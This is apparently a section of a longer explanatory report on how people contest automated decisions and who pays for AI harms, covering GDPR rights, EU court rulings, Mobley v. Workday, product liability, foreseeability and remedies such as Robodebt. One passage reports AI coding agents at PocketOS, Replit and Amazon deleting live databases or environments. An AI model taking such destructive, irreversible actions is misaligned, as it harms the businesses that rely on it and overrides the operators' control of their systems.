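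## How people contest a decision and who pays for the harm

A bank could rerun its model 30 times to check whether a sentence about religion led to an applicant's rejection for a loan, but it has little reason to do so unless someone can compel it. To get the decision corrected or win compensation, the applicant has to learn that an AI system was involved, get the reasons for the decision, find someone who is legally responsible and prove what happened, and her claim can fail at any of these steps.

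### Finding out that a system was involved

Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, applied for a customer service job at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), the court accepted that rejections in the middle of the night make it plausible that software made the decision.

A woman rejected by the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Her complaint led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, to sue. Hilbert recounts that the company's system had automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, shared among more than 200 applicants.

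Her test worked because the rule had no exceptions. GPT-3.5-turbo, the older model that slightly favoured White names, gave both versions of an application the same answer 94 per cent of the time, so a single applicant who tried the same test on it would almost certainly have learned nothing.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can request the data an organisation holds about them and ask whether it has made an automated decision about them. The request is normally free, and people don't need grounds for suspicion to make it. But they have to know whom to ask, and an applicant may never have heard of the company whose software ranked her.

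### The right to reasons in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

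Because of the word "solely", organisations can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result, but courts don't have to accept this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part to be little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. A union and a data rights group supported the drivers, but most people who get a bad decision don't have such help.

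People can also struggle to get an explanation when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a German consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, and asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. If that were right, the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which could not explain the score, rather than on the agency that had calculated it.

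According to National Law Review, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the Article 22 duties therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national law provided a valid exception.

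The same reasoning could reach companies that score job applicants or tenants. But the court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people below a certain score clearly qualifies, while one that refuses 60 might not, and an applicant doesn't know which kind of lender she is dealing with.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by datenschutz-notizen).

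The court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which means telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. This advice is practical, but the company can still pick the most harmless-looking counterfactual explanation.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The customer may still never see the information, but the company no longer decides this alone. The remedy is slow. In this case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, more than three years passed between the Austrian court's decision to refer it and the ruling.

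Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, somebody seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring, credit or welfare, can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even when a person took part in the decision.

The Act originally set this right to start on 2 August 2026, but the date is now less clear. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that the EU's institutions reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act. The main rules for these systems moved to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its August 2026 date. However, the postponed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until December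 2027. Until a court settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

### Colorado's smaller law

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original law was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the requirement to assess a system's impact and focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

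Companies will have to make disclosures after an "adverse outcome". Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this includes a materially worse price or rate of pay as well as reduced access to an opportunity or service. Including pay matters because a woman offered a lower salary has not been refused anything and would have no reason to ask about the decision. Much will depend on how "materially" is interpreted. The salary estimates that favoured male versions of a résumé differed by only 1 to 3 per cent, which an employer could call immaterial.

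The law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Skadden says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

### Whom to sue

Sometimes the responsible party is obvious. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that the case had one victim, one clear harm, a simple cause and a suitable tribunal, a rare combination.

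Mobley's position was much harder. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, and was turned down for all of them. Any one of those employers could say it had rejected one applicant among many, and a court would see no pattern. In 2023 he sued Workday instead.

Workday replied that it only sells software and that American discrimination law applies to employers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a supplier can be directly liable as an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. This holds whether the supplier uses people or software.

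Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so without the agency theory nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. That is a strong argument for the theory, since a supplier could otherwise profit from keeping its customers ignorant.

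The order rejected Mobley's claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let his claim of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without good justification, regardless of intent. At that stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found Workday liable for anything, although Hilbert writes that a company in this case "was held liable".

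News coverage has also confused two California cases. The "California lawsuit" in TechRadar's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* is Mobley's federal suit, to which he and three other plaintiffs added claims under California law. Lin let those claims continue on 22 June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

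The separate 2026 California case is against Eightfold AI. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on consumer-report law, which was written for credit files and gives people a chance to correct mistakes. If a court agrees that a candidate ranking is a consumer report, applicants could demand to see it without first showing that it was biased.

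Developers and the businesses that use their systems can also share responsibility. Colorado's new law makes both liable for discrimination according to their relative fault, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that it cancels contract terms that would shield either from paying for its own violations. Such terms could otherwise leave the whole cost with a small business that never saw how the model worked. Hilbert would divide liability similarly, by tracing the human choices at each stage, from the goal the developer set to the instructions the customer wrote. He acknowledges that deciding each party's share and proving fault inside an opaque model remain unsolved problems.

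### Getting the evidence

Mobley could identify a defendant but has struggled to get the records. His lawyers asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' data on applicants, and a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains why. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

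The judge ordered Workday to produce workforce reports about its own staff, since the company hires with the same tools. But Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. A company that follows this advice can learn that its system is unfair, but the people affected may never be able to use the result.

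Workday then used the missing evidence to argue against group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. The court had provisionally allowed a group age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In one filing, Workday asks the court to break up this group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. In the other, it opposes wider groups that could include millions of applicants. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data he received did not include it.

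The company fairly points out that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to turn them on, so there may be no single pattern to find. Its comparison between employers is less convincing. The plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the case because they had been rejected, so they would report many rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software were biased.

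A better test would compare older and younger applicants. Suppose the rejection rate for people over 40 was 4 percentage points higher than for younger people at employers without the feature, and 9 points higher at employers with it. If the two sets of employers were otherwise similar, the extra 5 points would suggest that the software was at fault. An analyst with the applications could estimate ages from graduation years, such as the 1995 on Mobley's résumé, even if nobody had recorded the ages.

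The court is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Lin has already ruled that the federal age law protects applicants as well as employees (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The hearing will come just over four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

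European law gives claimants a little more help. Once a person has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In 2012 the CJEU considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice refused to interview. It ruled that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that the company's refusal to give her any information could count against it in a national court. An employer's silence about an algorithm could presumably count against it too, though a judge would not have to treat it that way.

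### When a product injures someone

The EU has changed the rules on evidence for people physically harmed by a product. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older products. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

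If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

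Suppose a delivery robot drives into a woman standing on an empty pavement in daylight. She could rely on the obvious malfunction, and the manufacturer would have to show that something else was to blame. A patient who received a wrong dose from medical software would have a harder time proving a defect, since nothing visibly went wrong. In cases like his, the directive requires the court to presume a defect if he shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court can also presume that the defect caused his injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

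A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if its own later update introduced the defect. This would matter in a case like Waymo's August release. The manufacturer can still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not help a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and under its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. PocketOS, the company whose database an AI agent deleted, could not use the directive either, because only individuals can claim and the data was used for business. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based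 claims, including some about discrimination, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has been withdrawn.

### Harm that nobody predicted

Someone who sues a developer for negligence in the United States has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that courts consider what was foreseeable at up to three stages: whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care, whether it was careless, and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. At each stage, the developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did.

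This defence can sound convincing when the system is opaque. If a Waymo car had hit a child in autumn 2025, the company could have said that no engineer expected a new prediction method to trigger an old courtesy feature beside a stopped school bus. The child's lawyer would have replied that anyone could foresee a driverless car hitting a child near a school bus. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result may depend on which the judge adopts. Abungu cites other researchers who doubt that courts will choose consistently.

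The most common answer is that only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable. Abungu finds versions of this answer in the work of two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch. Britain's highest court applied the same idea in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The court held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not.

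This answer works well for physical injuries, but it needs a limit because every accident is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. A description such as "software may cause loss" would make a developer answerable for almost anything. Abungu therefore proposes a generous test only at the duty stage, where a court would accept that autonomous agents can injure people by malfunctioning, pursuing the wrong aims or being misused. Judges would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

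Abungu also argues that developers shouldn't benefit from unpredictability they chose, because they could have built systems that were easier to understand and often preferred better performance. This argument is more persuasive for a simple risk score than for a language model, which nobody yet knows how to make readable. Even with a language model, though, the developer chose to release it, and somebody chose what it could delete.

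The defence that the harm was unforeseeable also weakens with each incident. Before an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, Replit's agent had done much the same in July 2025. Medsker and Virmani describe another case from December 2025, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment instead of repairing a fault, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called it user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Whoever was at fault, a company that now gives an agent such broad permissions can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Public incident records therefore help future claimants as well as engineers.

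Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil has argued for extending it to the most advanced AI. The injured person would not have to identify a careless decision inside the company, and the developer would have a reason to look even for dangers that a court would not have blamed it for missing.

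The case against strict liability is that it can penalise a system for replacing something worse. In the invented example used earlier, human drivers cause 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles. If 300 of those involve carelessness, the drivers pay only for those 300. A company whose driverless fleet had 100 crashes over the same distance would pay for all 100, still far fewer than the human drivers pay for. But a fleet with 350 crashes would be safer than the human drivers, yet its company would pay for 50 more crashes than they do, which might keep the fleet off the road. Strict liability also makes the developer of a general model pay for harm from uses it cannot see or control, and a small developer may go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

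These objections seem weakest where one company builds, runs and updates the whole system, as Waymo does. That company can prevent the harm, insure against it and include the cost in its fares. When thousands of businesses adapt a model to their own purposes, a rule based on each party's fault is fairer, though harder for an injured person to use.

### What each route has achieved

Lawsuits are only one way to get a remedy, and some of the others have helped more people:

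| Route | Example | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | Robodebt, 2019 | Government conceded that a debt was unlawful | One claimant had to sue first |
| Collective suit for money | Robodebt, 2020 onwards | Two settlements | Took years |
| Political settlement | Dutch childcare benefits | €30,000 for each recognised victim | Needed a national scandal |
| Suit by campaign groups | SyRI, 2020 | Court stopped the system | No compensation |
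| Public-records request | Rotterdam's welfare model | Outsiders could test it | Public bodies only |
| Safety recall | Waymo | Repair for the whole fleet | No compensation |

In Australia, Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, whose debt the government had calculated by averaging her income. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the following year it promised refunds. A class action added A$112 million in 2021. Before legal costs, that was less than A$300 for each of the roughly 381,000 people the government had pursued.

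The Royal Commission then used its powers to obtain documents and testimony about what officials had known. The claimants' lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. This was more than four times the first settlement. Other factors, including a change of government, may have contributed to the increase, but the difference suggests how much claimants can lose when they have to settle without seeing the records.

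The Dutch government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim after a fairly light initial check. The check was light because the authority had often lost or withheld the files that parents would have needed as evidence. For about 40,000 parents, the payments come to roughly €1.2 billion. A flat sum is too little for a family that lost its home, so parents could also claim for their actual losses, but they had to document them and many waited years. More than 1,000 children of affected families had gone into care, which no payment could make up for, though nobody has established how many of them would have stayed at home without the debts.

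Campaign groups stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people as fraud risks, without needing an identified victim. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. Opacity usually protects the organisation that uses a system, but here the court ruled against the government partly because the system was too secret for anyone to check.

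Public-records requests are cheaper than lawsuits. Reporters used them to obtain and test Rotterdam's welfare model, though the city had already stopped using it. Private employers don't have to answer such requests, so one would not have helped Mobley. Recalls do apply to private companies and can happen before anyone is injured, but no American regulator can recall a hiring model the way NHTSA can recall a car.

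### Who is left without a remedy

The people with the weakest position are those who never find out, because all the rights to reasons depend on somebody asking.

Some people know they were harmed but have lost too little to sue. A seller whose weaker agent gets $2.68 less for each item, as in Anthropic's experiment, would have to sell about 370 items to lose $1,000, and few lawyers would take the case even then. A collective suit could combine such losses, but the claimants must prove that the losses have a common cause, which is the point Workday disputes.

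A third group has suffered harm that the law doesn't readily count as damage. An investigator might have searched the home of an Amsterdam welfare applicant whom the model wrongly flagged, and she might then have received her benefit in full. The GDPR allows compensation for distress, and the CJEU has ruled that the distress need not reach any minimum level, but she would still have to prove the distress and a breach of the law. There may be no breach if the model was lawful and calculated correctly, even if its error rates differed between groups.

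Businesses harmed by software agents mostly depend on their contracts for compensation. American negligence law often provides none for purely financial loss, and Abungu's proposals are limited to personal injury. If PocketOS had permanently lost its data, its compensation would probably have depended on terms of service that its suppliers wrote.
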